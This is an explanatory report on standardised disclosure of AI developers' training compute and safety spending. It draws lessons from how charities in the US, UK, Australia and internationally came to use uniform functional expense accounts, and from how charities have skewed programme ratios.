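# Standard reporting of AI training compute and safety spending

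## What would developers report, and who wants to know?

Companies that train large AI models use large amounts of computing to do so, and they also put some of their staff, money and chips into making the models safe. Under standard reporting, every developer would measure and present both quantities in the same way, so that readers could compare companies as they already do on revenue or debt. No accepted standard exists for either quantity. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, has argued for a computing standard, pointing out that money, energy and carbon emissions already have accounting standards.

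Developers publish figures, but these can't easily be compared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers on what they disclose about their main model. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run, the compute used for the whole project, and the project's cost. The developers whose models probably took the most compute, according to outside estimates, disclosed the least. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied a similar test to 41 releases of models that anyone can download, and only two met the criterion for final training compute. Some of the others gave hours of chip time or a compute budget, but not enough detail on the method or the stage of training.

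The largest developers also publish numbers, but in units of their own choosing. Anthropic's are in dollars. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* converts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

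Anthropic put about 6% of its research computing into safety work in one sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A month later, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 6% is a share of a total, while the 20% is added on top of other work and covers only monitoring, which is one kind of safety work. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much of its effort on safety. News reports can also change what a figure means. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes Anthropic's disclosure as a share of the company's computing resources that goes to "safety monitoring", which changes both what is counted and the total it is measured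 against.

### The quantities

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. Writers often confuse FLOP, which measures an amount of computing, with FLOP per second, which measures speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 1,000 seconds has done 10¹⁸ FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour, and converting it to FLOP requires knowing which chip it was and how heavily it was used.

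Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, under a stated rule about which stages count. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but, as Wan and colleagues note, no figure in 2025. Training starts with a long pre-training run on a huge body of data, followed by rounds of post-training that shape how the model behaves. The rule matters because a developer that leaves out a stage reports a lower total for the same work.

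Development compute is a broader measure that covers everything that went into creating the model, including experiments, discarded runs, data generation and any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from. IBM's disclosure, though in dollars, shows how large the difference can be. IBM reported that its small Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trying out training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. A rule that counts only the final pre-training run would include a fifth of that. Outsiders couldn't apply a rule that counts post-training but excludes its experiments, because IBM reports them as one item. Wan and colleagues read Writer's numbers as putting about 80% of the cost into the final run. The two disclosures don't show whether Writer works that differently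 from IBM or just defines its categories differently.

Safety expenditure is the money, staff time or computing that a developer assigns to reducing the risks of its AI systems, but there is no agreed definition of what counts. Suppose an engineer spends a month building a tool that stops a coding assistant from deleting files it shouldn't. The tool reduces a risk and also makes the product easier to sell, so one company could honestly book the month as safety and another as product development.

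### Standard, duty, assurance, enforcement

Calls for "transparency" about these figures often don't distinguish between four separate things, and a developer can supply one without the others.

An accounting standard is a shared rule for what to count, how to measure it and how to present it. It can exist without anyone having to follow it. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, with worked examples and a three-page template, but a developer that ignores it breaks no rule. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) likewise proposes a standard table for the final training run, with rows for the duration, the number and model of the chips, how heavily the run used them, and the data centre's location.

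A reporting duty is a legal or contractual obligation to file or publish a figure, and it can exist without a standard. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists facts that developers could share before a large training run, including the expected compute in FLOP. If a law required that figure without defining it, every developer would report a number, but each would decide for itself whether to include post-training or discarded runs.

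Assurance is an independent accountant's or auditor's stated opinion on whether readers can rely on the reported figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host outside evaluators who will monitor metrics such as its figures on how it allocates computing. That is a step towards assurance, but the evaluators would also have to sign a statement that the figures are right.

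Enforcement covers what happens to a developer that files late, files falsely or doesn't file. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, treat enforcement separately from the duty to file. Three of their four proposals concern which companies must report and what they must disclose. The fourth is to bring enforcement cases, which they expect to make the rules more precise faster than exhortation would.

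Anthropic's 6% figure shows how little one of these achieves alone. The company chose the counting rule and published the number voluntarily, without an auditor's opinion. The number may well be accurate, but outsiders can't compare it with a rival's and have no assurance that next year's will follow the same rule.

### Who would use the figures

Lawmakers have the most direct need. Belfield observes that rules for the most capable models often use a compute threshold to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. If a law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for post-training, the model falls under the law only if post-training counts. Without a counting rule, the company that the law is meant to bind decides whether it does. Belfield adds that officials who know a run's expected compute, duration and dataset size can check whether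 the numbers are consistent, and ask questions if they aren't. This check relies on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's compute, data and performance.

Investors want spending reported in dollars. In October 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly complained that the leading AI companies had raised vast sums while disclosing less about their finances than listed companies must. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus, but it still doesn't disclose how it decides the split of its computing between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That split affects how profitable the product looks, since computing booked as research isn't counted in the cost of serving customers. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff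 costs from its other expenses.

Safety researchers care more about where the computing goes than about the total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing in GPU-hours by type of work and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their two example disclosures, that share is 66% for a company that isn't slowing down and 20% for one that is. A safety percentage wouldn't reveal whether a company is slowing down, because a company whose research budget doubles can keep the same percentage and still double the computing behind new capabilities. Without such logs, outsiders rely on crude proxies, such as counting how many of a company's publications have titles about safety.

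The public's interests are more varied. Some people want to know about energy use and emissions, which can't be worked out from FLOP alone because the same computing has a different footprint in a different data centre. Others want to know whether companies that talk about danger act on it. Campaigners already grade companies for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Comparable spending figures would give graders firmer evidence, but would also tempt them to rank companies by a single percentage.

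Rival developers would read the figures more closely than anyone. Part of their interest is commercial, as companies fear. But Scripps News reported in September 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had voiced support for slowing frontier development while continuing to build. A company that is willing to slow down only if its competitors do has a strong reason to want their figures and a rule they can't bend.

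Some of these readers need FLOP per model, while others need dollars per quarter, shares of chip time, or energy use at a location, so no single headline number will serve them all. An itemised compute account could serve most of them. This is a report that lists each use of computing, with the estimates and exclusions behind the total.

### Objections

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Belfield accepts that compute figures could give competitors insight into a model's performance and its developer's costs, and that training dates could hint at when the model will be released. The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised public transparency, except where revealing such information would do commercial harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. Belfield proposes giving sensitive details to governments and publishing less. That seems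 right for plans, but trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a model's total training compute once the model is on sale and competitors can test it themselves. IBM and Writer publish their totals, though neither is competing to build the most capable model.

Cost is a lesser problem. Belfield argues that developers already hold the information and that the paperwork costs a small fraction of the price of a training run. CSET agrees that many large companies track their computing by project, but adds that record-keeping sometimes differs even between divisions of one company. Reconciling the records would take real work, but it would probably be cheap compared with computing bills in the billions.

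The concern about false precision is harder to dismiss. Wan and colleagues record that AI21 Labs' 2024 disclosure gave training compute as 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and carbon emissions as between 2 and 300 tonnes. The carbon range at least shows how uncertain the estimate is. A standard can require rounding and a statement of method, but journalists can still quote the number without them.

The most serious objection is that readers will mistake inputs for results. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI's 20% would fall if its engineers found a more efficient way to run the same monitoring, so a lower figure could reflect better work. Even high spending can't show that a model is safe. Spending figures are better at exposing neglect, because a company that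 spends almost nothing on safety has probably not done much of it.

### Why compare developers with charities?

Charities have long faced this last problem. Profit roughly measures a business's success, but a food bank with a large surplus may have handed out too little food. Charity accounts in many countries therefore sort costs by purpose, typically into programmes, management and fundraising, which is called functional expense reporting. Donors then look at the programme ratio, the share of spending that the charity classes as serving its mission. A developer's safety share is the same kind of number, because it concerns a purpose that profit doesn't measure and the organisation being judged classifies its own spending. Charities also have costs that serve two purposes, such as a leaflet that teaches people about a disease and asks them for money, much as the engineer's tool served both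 safety and sales.

The comparison with charities does little to explain why developers would comply. Charities disclose their accounts in return for tax relief and gifts, which governments and donors can withhold. Private developers get their money from investors and customers and have made no such agreement about safety. Strauss and O'Reilly come close to proposing one when they argue that a company drawing on the public's savings at scale should meet the disclosure standards of a public company. That would cover a developer that raises outside capital, but it would change less at Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory, whose parent companies are already listed and own the computing hardware. Epoch AI finds it hard to tell from outside how much of that hardware the laboratories use.

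Charities also want to score well, since donors reward a high programme ratio, sometimes too eagerly. It isn't obvious who would reward a developer for a high safety share. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) clustered in the middle of their transparency ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from an excellent one.

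## How did charities and other non-commercial bodies get uniform accounts?

Charities kept accounts long before they had common rules for what to include, and those rules developed differently in each country. In the United States, accountants wrote the rules and funders insisted on them. Britain wrote a voluntary recommendation into law, and Australian governments agreed to accept a single set of bookkeeping headings. A voluntary international standard followed in 2025. In each case it matters who wrote the rules, what made organisations follow them, and who checks the results.

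### United States

In the 1970s, the accounting guidance for an American non-profit depended on what kind of non-profit it was. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, published an audit guide for colleges in 1973, another for voluntary health and welfare organisations in 1974, and a statement for many of the remaining non-profits in 1978. FASB's *Financial Statements of Not-for-Profit Organizations* (1993) describes how non-profits' accounts still differed in the early 1990s. Most hospitals and trade associations reported on the organisation as a whole. Universities, museums and religious bodies often reported on separate funds, and many gave no overall result. Welfare charities generally broke down their costs by purpose and by type, which most other non-profits didn't do.

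The guides put pressure on the accountants who signed off the accounts, even though they weren't law. The AICPA told members to be prepared to justify any departure from its guide for welfare charities. The weakness was that there were several guides at once, so AICPA's *Reporting of related entities by not-for-profit organizations* (1994) had to amend four documents to change the rules on one subject.

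People outside the profession also wanted a single set of accounting rules. The Filer Commission, a privately funded panel on philanthropy chaired by the insurance executive John Filer, sat from 1973 to 1975. It recommended that larger charities publish detailed annual reports, and its accounting advisers wanted all charities to use the same principles. But the commission could not enforce its recommendations, and a common standard for presenting accounts did not appear for another 18 years.

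That standard came from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose rules American accountants treat as "generally accepted accounting principles", or GAAP. FASB took up non-profit accounting in March 1986 and encouraged the AICPA to study how the statements should look. It published 26 questions for comment in August 1989, which drew more than 150 responses, and a full draft in October 1992, which drew more than 280 letters. All seven board members voted for the final text, Statement 117, in June 1993.

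FASB also ran a trial in which twenty organisations redid their accounts under the draft rules and showed them to 39 people who use such accounts. Some participants asked FASB to keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well the new layout worked.

The board admitted that weighing costs against benefits was "unavoidably subjective", because the two have no common measure. It also had to balance conflicting needs, since the people who benefit from better accounts don't directly bear the cost of producing them. It kept costs down by generally asking no more of non-profits than of businesses and by giving them some choice over layout. Organisations with less than $5 million in assets and less than $1 million in annual expenses got an extra year to comply.

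Statement 117 requires three financial statements, which show what an organisation owns and owes, how that changed over the year, and how cash moved in and out. The 1993 version also required organisations to divide net assets (what is left after subtracting debts) by whether donors had restricted their use permanently, temporarily or not at all.

The rule on expenses matters most for comparison with AI developers. Every non-profit had to report its expenses by function, separating programme services from supporting activities such as management, fundraising and recruiting members. Voluntary health and welfare organisations also had to publish a grid, with types of cost down one side and purposes across the top. If such a charity spent $100,000 on salaries, one row might show $70,000 for a vaccination programme, $20,000 for management and $10,000 for fundraising. FASB encouraged other non-profits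 to report costs by type as well, but didn't require it.

Statement 117 covers how to present figures but not when to count them. For donations, a companion standard, Statement 116, requires a charity to count an unconditional pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives later. Without this rule, two charities could have used the same layout and still reported different incomes from identical gifts. Glazer and Jaenicke, who advised the AICPA's committee on non-profits, wrote that the sector had perhaps never had to absorb so many accounting standards in one period.

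FASB extended the combined breakdown to all non-profits in 2016. The same update cut the three classes of net assets to two, with and without donor restrictions, and required organisations to explain how they divide shared costs between purposes. According to Accounting Today's *Big Changes on the Way for Nonprofit Accounting*, the revision grew out of an advisory committee that FASB formed in 2009, and FASB's research found that readers mostly wanted to know what resources non-profits have and how they use them. Most non-profits had followed a common standard for more than two decades before they had to show the breakdown that readers probably cared about most.

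FASB can't fine a charity that ignores its rules. The rules have force because lenders, large foundations, many state governments and the federal government ask for audited accounts. An auditor who finds a serious departure from GAAP has to say so in the audit report.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has its own reporting form for charities, Form 990. Most tax-exempt organisations other than churches must file some version of it every year, a duty that dates from the early 1940s, half a century before Statement 117. Charities that file the full version fill in a grid much like the welfare charities' one. Filers may use cash accounting, which records a cost when the organisation pays it, or accrual accounting, which records the cost when the organisation incurs it, so two charities' figures in the same box can mean different things.

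Smaller organisations can also report less. An organisation with annual receipts of $50,000 or less normally sends a short electronic notice, and one with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can use a shorter form. An organisation that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption. When the IRS first applied this rule, in 2011, about 275,000 organisations lost their exemptions, though many had probably stopped operating. The IRS examines only a small share of the forms, but it makes them public, so donors and journalists can do some of the checking.

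Organisations that spend federal grants face the strictest rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set these out over several decades in numbered circulars, with separate ones for universities, other non-profits, and state and local governments. The Single Audit Act of 1984 replaced separate audits of each grant to state and local governments with one audit of the whole organisation, and OMB's Circular A-133 extended this to non-profits in 1990. In 2013 OMB merged the main circulars into one document, the Uniform Guidance. For financial years starting on or after 1 October 2024, the single audit applies to organisations that spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year, up from $750,000.

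A single audit covers much more than an ordinary one. The auditor tests whether the organisation obeyed the terms of its major grants and whether its internal controls work, and the report goes into a federal database. If the auditor finds problems, the agency that gave the grant can hold back payments, disallow costs or end the grant. The auditor also reports on the ordinary financial statements, which brings FASB's rules to organisations that FASB has no power over. The profession made this part of its routine. AICPA's *Checklists and Illustrative Financial Statements for Not-for-Profit Organizations* includes a checklist for reports on A-133 audits alongside its illustrations of ordinary accounts.

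The Uniform Guidance covers employees who split their time. A grantee must support the wages it charges to a grant with records of the work people actually did, and an estimate made in advance isn't enough on its own. This is the closest precedent for the engineer whose month of work served both safety and sales.

### United Kingdom

In 1981 a study by Bird and Morgan-Jones found that large British charities were accounting for similar items in very different ways. The accounting profession's standards committee responded in 1988 with a Statement of Recommended Practice, or SORP, for charities. Following it was voluntary, and researchers who examined charity accounts over the next few years found that many charities didn't.

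The Charities Acts of 1992 and 1993 then gave ministers the power to prescribe how charities present their accounts. Regulations took effect in 1996, alongside a SORP that the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, had rewritten in 1995. The current government guidance, *Changes to charity accounting and reporting*, states that any charity that prepares accruals accounts must follow the SORP. Smaller charities that aren't companies can still keep a simple record of money received and paid.

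The regulations that England and Wales adopted in 2008 named the 2005 edition of the SORP. When a new edition replaced it in 2015, charities had to follow the new one and add a note explaining that they had departed from the regulations to give a true and fair view. A law that names a standard therefore needs a way to keep up with later editions. This would matter even more for a rule on counting AI training compute, because training methods change much faster than charity accounting.

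The charity regulators of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland now write the SORP together, as *Shift to more proportionate accounting regime for UK charities* explains. The SORP explains how charities should apply FRS 102, a general British accounting standard that many companies also use, and adds guidance on matters that only charities face.

The latest edition came out on 31 October 2025, after a consultation earlier that year (Civil Society, *Three tiers of accounting rules confirmed as new Charities SORP published*, 2025). It applies to accounting periods that start on or after 1 January 2026, and it sorts charities into three tiers by income. Tier 1 covers incomes up to £500,000, tier 2 those above that and up to £15 million, and tier 3 anything higher. *Summary of changes*, from ICAEW, one of Britain's main accountancy bodies, explains that each tier adds to the requirements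 for the trustees' annual report, so the largest charities have to consider all three sets.

Charities in tiers 2 and 3 must report costs by activity, to show how they used their money to further their aims. Tier 1 charities can instead list types of cost, or use the headings from their own books if readers can understand them, according to Liberty Accounts' *SORP 2026*, a guide from an accounting software company. A small charity with one employee therefore doesn't have to divide that person's salary between activities. But readers may be unable to compare how much two small food banks spend on food, even if both follow the SORP.

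The new SORP also eases the requirement for cash-flow statements, raising the income threshold from £500,000 to £15 million. Charities SORP's *Summary of changes SORP 2026* notes that a charity below £15 million still needs the statement if it is too big to count as a small entity under FRS 102. A sector standard built on a general one can relax only the requirements it added itself.

Outside checking depends on size too, under a separate set of thresholds. ACAT's *Charity Regulation Update* (2025) lists the changes that the government announced in October 2025:

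| Type of check | Old income threshold | New income threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examination | £25,000 | £40,000 |
| Examination by a qualified accountant | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Full audit | £1 million | £1.5 million |

An independent examiner reports only whether anything suggests that the accounts are wrong, while an auditor gives an opinion that they are right. The new thresholds apply from 30 September 2026, according to ICAEW's *New financial thresholds effective 30 September 2026*. The government did not change the income thresholds for registering (£5,000), filing an annual return (£10,000) or filing an annual report (£25,000). So fewer charities now need an audit, but just as many have to file in public.

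British charities have good reasons to comply. The Charity Commission can open an inquiry into a charity that doesn't file its accounts, and donors can see on the Commission's public register when accounts are late. A charity that gave up its status to avoid the rules would also lose its tax relief.

### Australia

Australia had a National Standard Chart of Accounts more than two years before it had a charity regulator. A chart of accounts is the list of headings a bookkeeper uses to record transactions. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) wrote the national one for non-profits, along with a data dictionary that explains which transactions belong under which heading. QUT's *The National Standard Chart of Accounts* traces the project to a lack of standard accounting among non-profits, particularly those that deliver services for government. A charity with grants from three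 departments might have to report the same laptop as equipment to one, as administration to another and as a programme cost to the third.

The governments that gave the grants agreed to fix this on 7 December 2009. Meeting as the Council of Australian Governments (COAG), federal and state leaders decided to adopt a standard chart of accounts for new funding agreements with non-profits. Bright Law's *Not-for-profits reform* gives the deadlines as 1 July 2010 where possible and 1 July 2011 for the rest. Pro Bono Australia's *COAG Approves NFP Standard Chart of Accounts* (2010) reported that leaders approved an implementation plan in April 2010. QUT had written separate versions for individual states and territories, and QUT (2011) aligned them in a national version that May.

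The Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC) opened in December 2012. The university handed the chart over to it the following June, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Deal to Standardise NFP Accounting* (2013). Creating the regulator had been much harder than getting governments to agree on the chart. Pascoe, its first commissioner, recalls in *ACNC five years* that leading charities took two decades to convince politicians, during which there were six parliamentary inquiries.

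Before the chart was introduced, the trade publication Third Sector reported that it would be compulsory for state and federal departments but optional for non-profits, which is an unusual arrangement. The regulator, the ACNC, similarly says in *National Standard Chart of Accounts* that all Australian governments have agreed to accept the chart when they ask non-profits for financial information. Charities that adopt it get simpler paperwork. This is a weaker incentive than the threat of losing a tax exemption, but it costs the government very little.

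Queensland Treasury's *Chart of Accounts for Nonprofit Organisations* says it is mainly for small and medium-sized non-profits without an accounting department. These organisations would find a full accounting standard hardest to follow. Larger non-profits can keep their own ledgers and adopt only the data dictionary, so that terms mean the same thing across organisations even when their ledgers are organised differently.

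The chart does less than the American and British standards. It sets out where a bookkeeper should record a cost, but not which statements to publish or how to present them to donors. Nobody specifically audits an organisation's use of the chart either. A department can query a grant report that doesn't add up, and the ACNC requires larger charities to have their accounts reviewed or audited, but those checks concern the accounts as a whole.

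### International standards

Charities that work across borders have to deal with many such systems. Ian Carruthers, who now runs the foundation behind the new international standard, called the situation "a complete mess" in Devex's *New global nonprofit accounting standard aims to save NGOs millions*, because organisations have to keep several sets of books. Countries don't even agree on which kind of rules should apply. INPRF's *Introducing INPAS* (2026) lists China and Turkey as having national standards for non-profits, while South Africa and Brazil permit or require some non-profits to use standards written for companies. Company standards give little guidance on grants, donations in kind or restricted gifts.

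The International Non-Profit Accounting Standard (INPAS) is an attempt to fill the gap. It goes back to a 2014 survey in which 72% of respondents supported an international standard. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the rules that companies use in much of the world, was the obvious body to write one. In 2016 it decided not to widen its remit, though it agreed to engage with future efforts. The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), a British professional body, and Humentum, a non-profit that helps other non-profits manage their money, took on the work in 2019. Neither had official authority over charities. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations paid for the launch.

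CIPFA and Humentum then consulted on three drafts. According to CIPFA's *First global accounting standard for non-profits launched* (2025), 358 organisations from 86 countries gave input before the standard came out on 20 October 2025. The standard covers grants and restricted funds, and requires a narrative report of the organisation's activities as well as the figures. It comes with a guide to harmonised grant reporting, which is probably the part that would save charities the most work. The new International Non-Profit Reporting Foundation (INPRF) now maintains the standard.

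None of the three can make anybody use it. Large funders could, by asking for INPAS accounts in their grant agreements. Humentum says the project involved a reference group of donors, including the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, the Global Fund and Britain's Foreign Office. But belonging to the group doesn't commit a funder to giving up its own templates, and the standard will save a charity little if each funder still asks for a separate report.

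Adoption has only just begun. ICAEW's *Introducing INPAS* describes an ambition for at least ten countries to adopt the standard by 2030. KPMG's *Strengthening non profit transparency with INPAS* (May 2026) noted that most jurisdictions hadn't formally adopted INPAS. In Uganda, regulators and accountants presented the standard at a symposium in March 2026 (Businge, *New global accounting standard unveiled for NGOs amid shrinking donor funding*, 2026).

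Kenya has gone furthest among the countries that have published detailed plans. It could move quickly because its accountants' institute, ICPAK, has a legal mandate to set accounting standards and had helped write INPAS. ICPAK's *Roadmap for Adoption of the International Non-Profit Accounting Standard (INPAS) in Kenya* (2026) allows voluntary use for periods starting from 1 January 2026, and requires the financial statements from 1 January 2028 and the narrative report a year later. ICPAK's *Adoption of International Non-Profit Accounting Standard (INPAS) in Kenya* explains that this staging follows the standard's transition rules, which let organisations leave out the narrative report for the first two years.

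The Kenyan requirement is not yet settled. An addendum to the roadmap describes INPAS as an alternative for qualifying organisations, alongside two existing standards for companies. ICPAK is still working with the regulator of registered public benefit organisations to make INPAS the required standard for them. ICPAK also has to decide who qualifies. Charitable trusts probably do, trade unions mostly don't because they serve their own members, and community groups and societies need a case-by-case assessment. Kenya still has to give the requirement legal force before 2028.

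The equivalent rules for governments, the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS), have existed since 2000 and give some idea of how long voluntary adoption can take. They centre on accrual accounting, under which a government reports, for example, the pensions it has promised but not yet paid. Of the 169 governments that the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and CIPFA track, 31% used accrual accounts in 2024, compared with 29% in 2020, according to The Trusted Professional's *Public Sector Gradually Moves Toward Accrual Accounting*. The share using IPSAS itself is lower. IFAC and CIPFA's *International Public Sector Financial Accountability Index 2025 Status Report* (2025) shows that many governments with accrual accounts follow national standards instead, some of which only refer to IPSAS.

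Governments are forecast to switch to accrual accounting much faster than they have so far. JICPA (2025), the Japanese accountants' institute, summarises the index's counts as 39 accrual governments in 2018, 53 in 2024 and a predicted 95 in 2030. That would mean 42 governments switching in six years, after 14 did so in the previous six. Some have set deadlines. The Turks and Caicos Islands plan to make IPSAS mandatory by 2030, and St Vincent Times' *Turks and Caicos Islands leads the way implementing international accounting standards* reports that the islands' social insurance board has finished the first phase of its switch. The board now has a plan and templates but has not yet produced its first IPSAS accounts.

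Progress is slow partly because the people who favour the standards can't adopt them. IFAC's *International Standards 2024 Global Adoption Snapshot* (2024) found that 94% of its member bodies had no direct authority to adopt public-sector standards in their countries. Governments make that decision, and they would be imposing the rules on themselves. Lenders such as the World Bank can press a government that needs to borrow, but they have little influence over Germany, Italy or Japan, which JICPA lists as only partly using accrual accounting.

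### Conditions for adoption

Four conditions recur in these histories, though not every standard had all of them.

| Condition | FASB's statements (US) | Charities SORP (UK) | Standard chart (Australia) | INPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can withhold something | Yes: grants, loans and, for Form 990, tax exemption | Not in 1988; yes once the law required it | Weakly: governments hold the grants but made the chart optional | Not yet, outside national law or funders' terms |
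| Auditors already in place | Yes, with their own guides since the 1970s | Yes | Yes, but they don't check use of the chart | Depends on the country |
| Lighter rules for small bodies | Later start; shorter tax forms; single audit only above a threshold | Three tiers, and examination in place of audit | Designed for small bodies | Two-year phase-in, whatever the size |
| Years of preparation | 7, from 1986 to 1993 | 15, from the 1981 study to the 1996 regulations | State versions first, then about 18 months to a national one | 11, from the 2014 survey to 2025 |

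Uniform accounts seem to depend most on someone being able to withhold something from bodies that don't comply. Britain comes closest to a before-and-after test. The accounting profession backed the 1988 SORP and auditors were available to apply it, but many charities ignored it until the law required compliance. The Charity Commission also rewrote the SORP in 1995, so the better text alone may have persuaded some charities. But INPAS and IPSAS fit the same pattern, since both are thoroughly drafted and have expert support, yet their adoption has depended on governments choosing to act.

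A long consultation seems to help ensure that organisations can apply the rules when they arrive, though it doesn't make up for a lack of leverage. After seven years of work, FASB could argue that most non-profits already had the information systems they needed. Australia's national chart moved faster, partly because versions for individual states already existed.

An audit profession also takes years to build, and all the national cases could rely on an existing one. American auditors had been applying the AICPA's guides to non-profits for about two decades before Statement 117, so FASB had to change what they checked but didn't have to train them from scratch. Having auditors doesn't guarantee that organisations classify their costs honestly, but it meant that somebody could apply the rules.

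Lighter rules for small bodies probably made the standards easier to accept, but they also made accounts harder to compare. Britain lets charities below £500,000 choose their own spending headings, and FASB didn't require the combined breakdown from most non-profits until 2016. The concessions also don't always go to the organisations that readers care least about. A large American university, for example, was as free as a small museum to omit the breakdown by type of cost.

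Uniform accounts don't depend on having a national charity regulator. The United States has never had a dedicated one, and relies on the tax authority, state officials, grant-making agencies and private auditors. Australia's standard chart of accounts was in use before its national regulator, the ACNC, existed. Britain had a regulator in 1988, the Charity Commission, but that didn't make charities follow a recommendation they could legally ignore.

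## How reliable are figures that an organisation sorts by its own purposes?

An accounting standard can require a charity to report its costs by purpose, but the charity's own staff decide which purpose each cost served. They know which choice will make the charity look better, because donors, foundations and rating sites judge it by the resulting figures, usually through the programme ratio. American researchers have tested how far this distorts the figures, mostly by checking charities' public tax form, Form 990, against other records of the same money.

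### How a charity sorts its costs

Direct costs are easy to classify because each serves a single purpose. A vaccination charity, for example, records the cost of its vaccines under programmes and a hired fundraiser's fee under fundraising.

Shared costs, such as rent, support several purposes. The charity splits them with an allocation key, which is a measure of how much each purpose uses. Suppose an office costs $60,000 a year, and programme staff occupy 70% of the floor but make up only half of the staff. The charity could reasonably charge programmes $42,000, using floor space as the key, or $30,000, using headcount.

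Wages are the largest cost at many charities, and the obvious way to divide them by purpose is by staff time, which only works if somebody records that time. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*, by Wing, Pollak and colleagues, describes a survey of about 1,500 American non-profits in which barely a third tracked staff time by purpose in each pay period. The same project studied nine organisations in depth. At most of them, one or two employees decided once a year, from memory, how everyone had spent their time (Urban Institute, 2004).

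Joint costs come from an activity that asks for money and also serves another purpose, such as a letter that advises parents about drugs and includes a donation card. American rules treat the letter's whole cost as fundraising unless the letter passes three tests, set out in the Journal of Accountancy's *How NFPs should allocate joint costs* (2014). The purpose test requires the letter to call for a specific action that helps the charity's mission, such as parents talking to their children about drugs. A letter also fails this test if most of someone's pay for working on it depends on the money it raises. The audience test requires the charity to have chosen the recipients because they can use the advice, so a mailing to past donors normally fails. The content test requires the material itself to support the programme, and describing a problem isn't enough.

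A charity that passes all three tests can divide the joint costs by any rational method that it applies consistently. It could divide them in proportion to the lines of text devoted to each purpose, the direct costs of each part, or the estimated cost of producing each part alone. The AICPA's *Proposed statement of position* (1993), a draft of the current rule, gave examples of acceptable methods but did not require or prohibit any.

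The choice can matter a lot. A charity might spend $1 million a year: $500,000 on counselling, $90,000 on management, $50,000 on fundraising events and $360,000 on a mailing to parents that contains both advice and an appeal for donations. Within the mailing, $20,000 pays for writing the advice, $40,000 for writing the appeal and printing donation cards, and $300,000 for printing and postage shared by the two. The advice takes up 70 of the letter's 100 lines but accounts for a third of the direct costs.

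| Programme spending | Split by lines of text | Split by direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Writing the advice | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of printing and postage | $210,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$730,000** | **$620,000** |
| **Programme ratio** | **73%** | **62%** |

A donor comparing two such charities would see a gap of 11 points between organisations that did the same work. If the charity had instead posted the letter to past donors, all $360,000 would count as fundraising and the ratio would be 50%. A charity must disclose in its full accounts the total of the joint costs it split and how much went to each purpose, so readers can move the programme share back to fundraising and see how far the ratio falls.

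Donated goods can also change the ratio. Food banks count the value of the food they give away as programme spending, which makes their overhead (management and fundraising) look small. StratusLIVE, a software vendor, notes that the rating organisation CharityWatch leaves most donated goods out of its calculation for this reason. A charity that puts a high value on these gifts looks more efficient without doing anything differently. California's attorney general accused the Catholic Medical Mission Board of creating this illusion of efficiency with donations from drug companies, according to *California cites charity over gifts-in-kind valuations, financial reporting*.

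### Fundraising that costs nothing

The disagreements so far are between defensible methods, but many charities have also reported figures that are hard to believe. The Zoological Society of Cincinnati took in $19.1 million in private donations from 1996 to 1998 and reported spending nothing to raise it (Lipman 2000, *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*).

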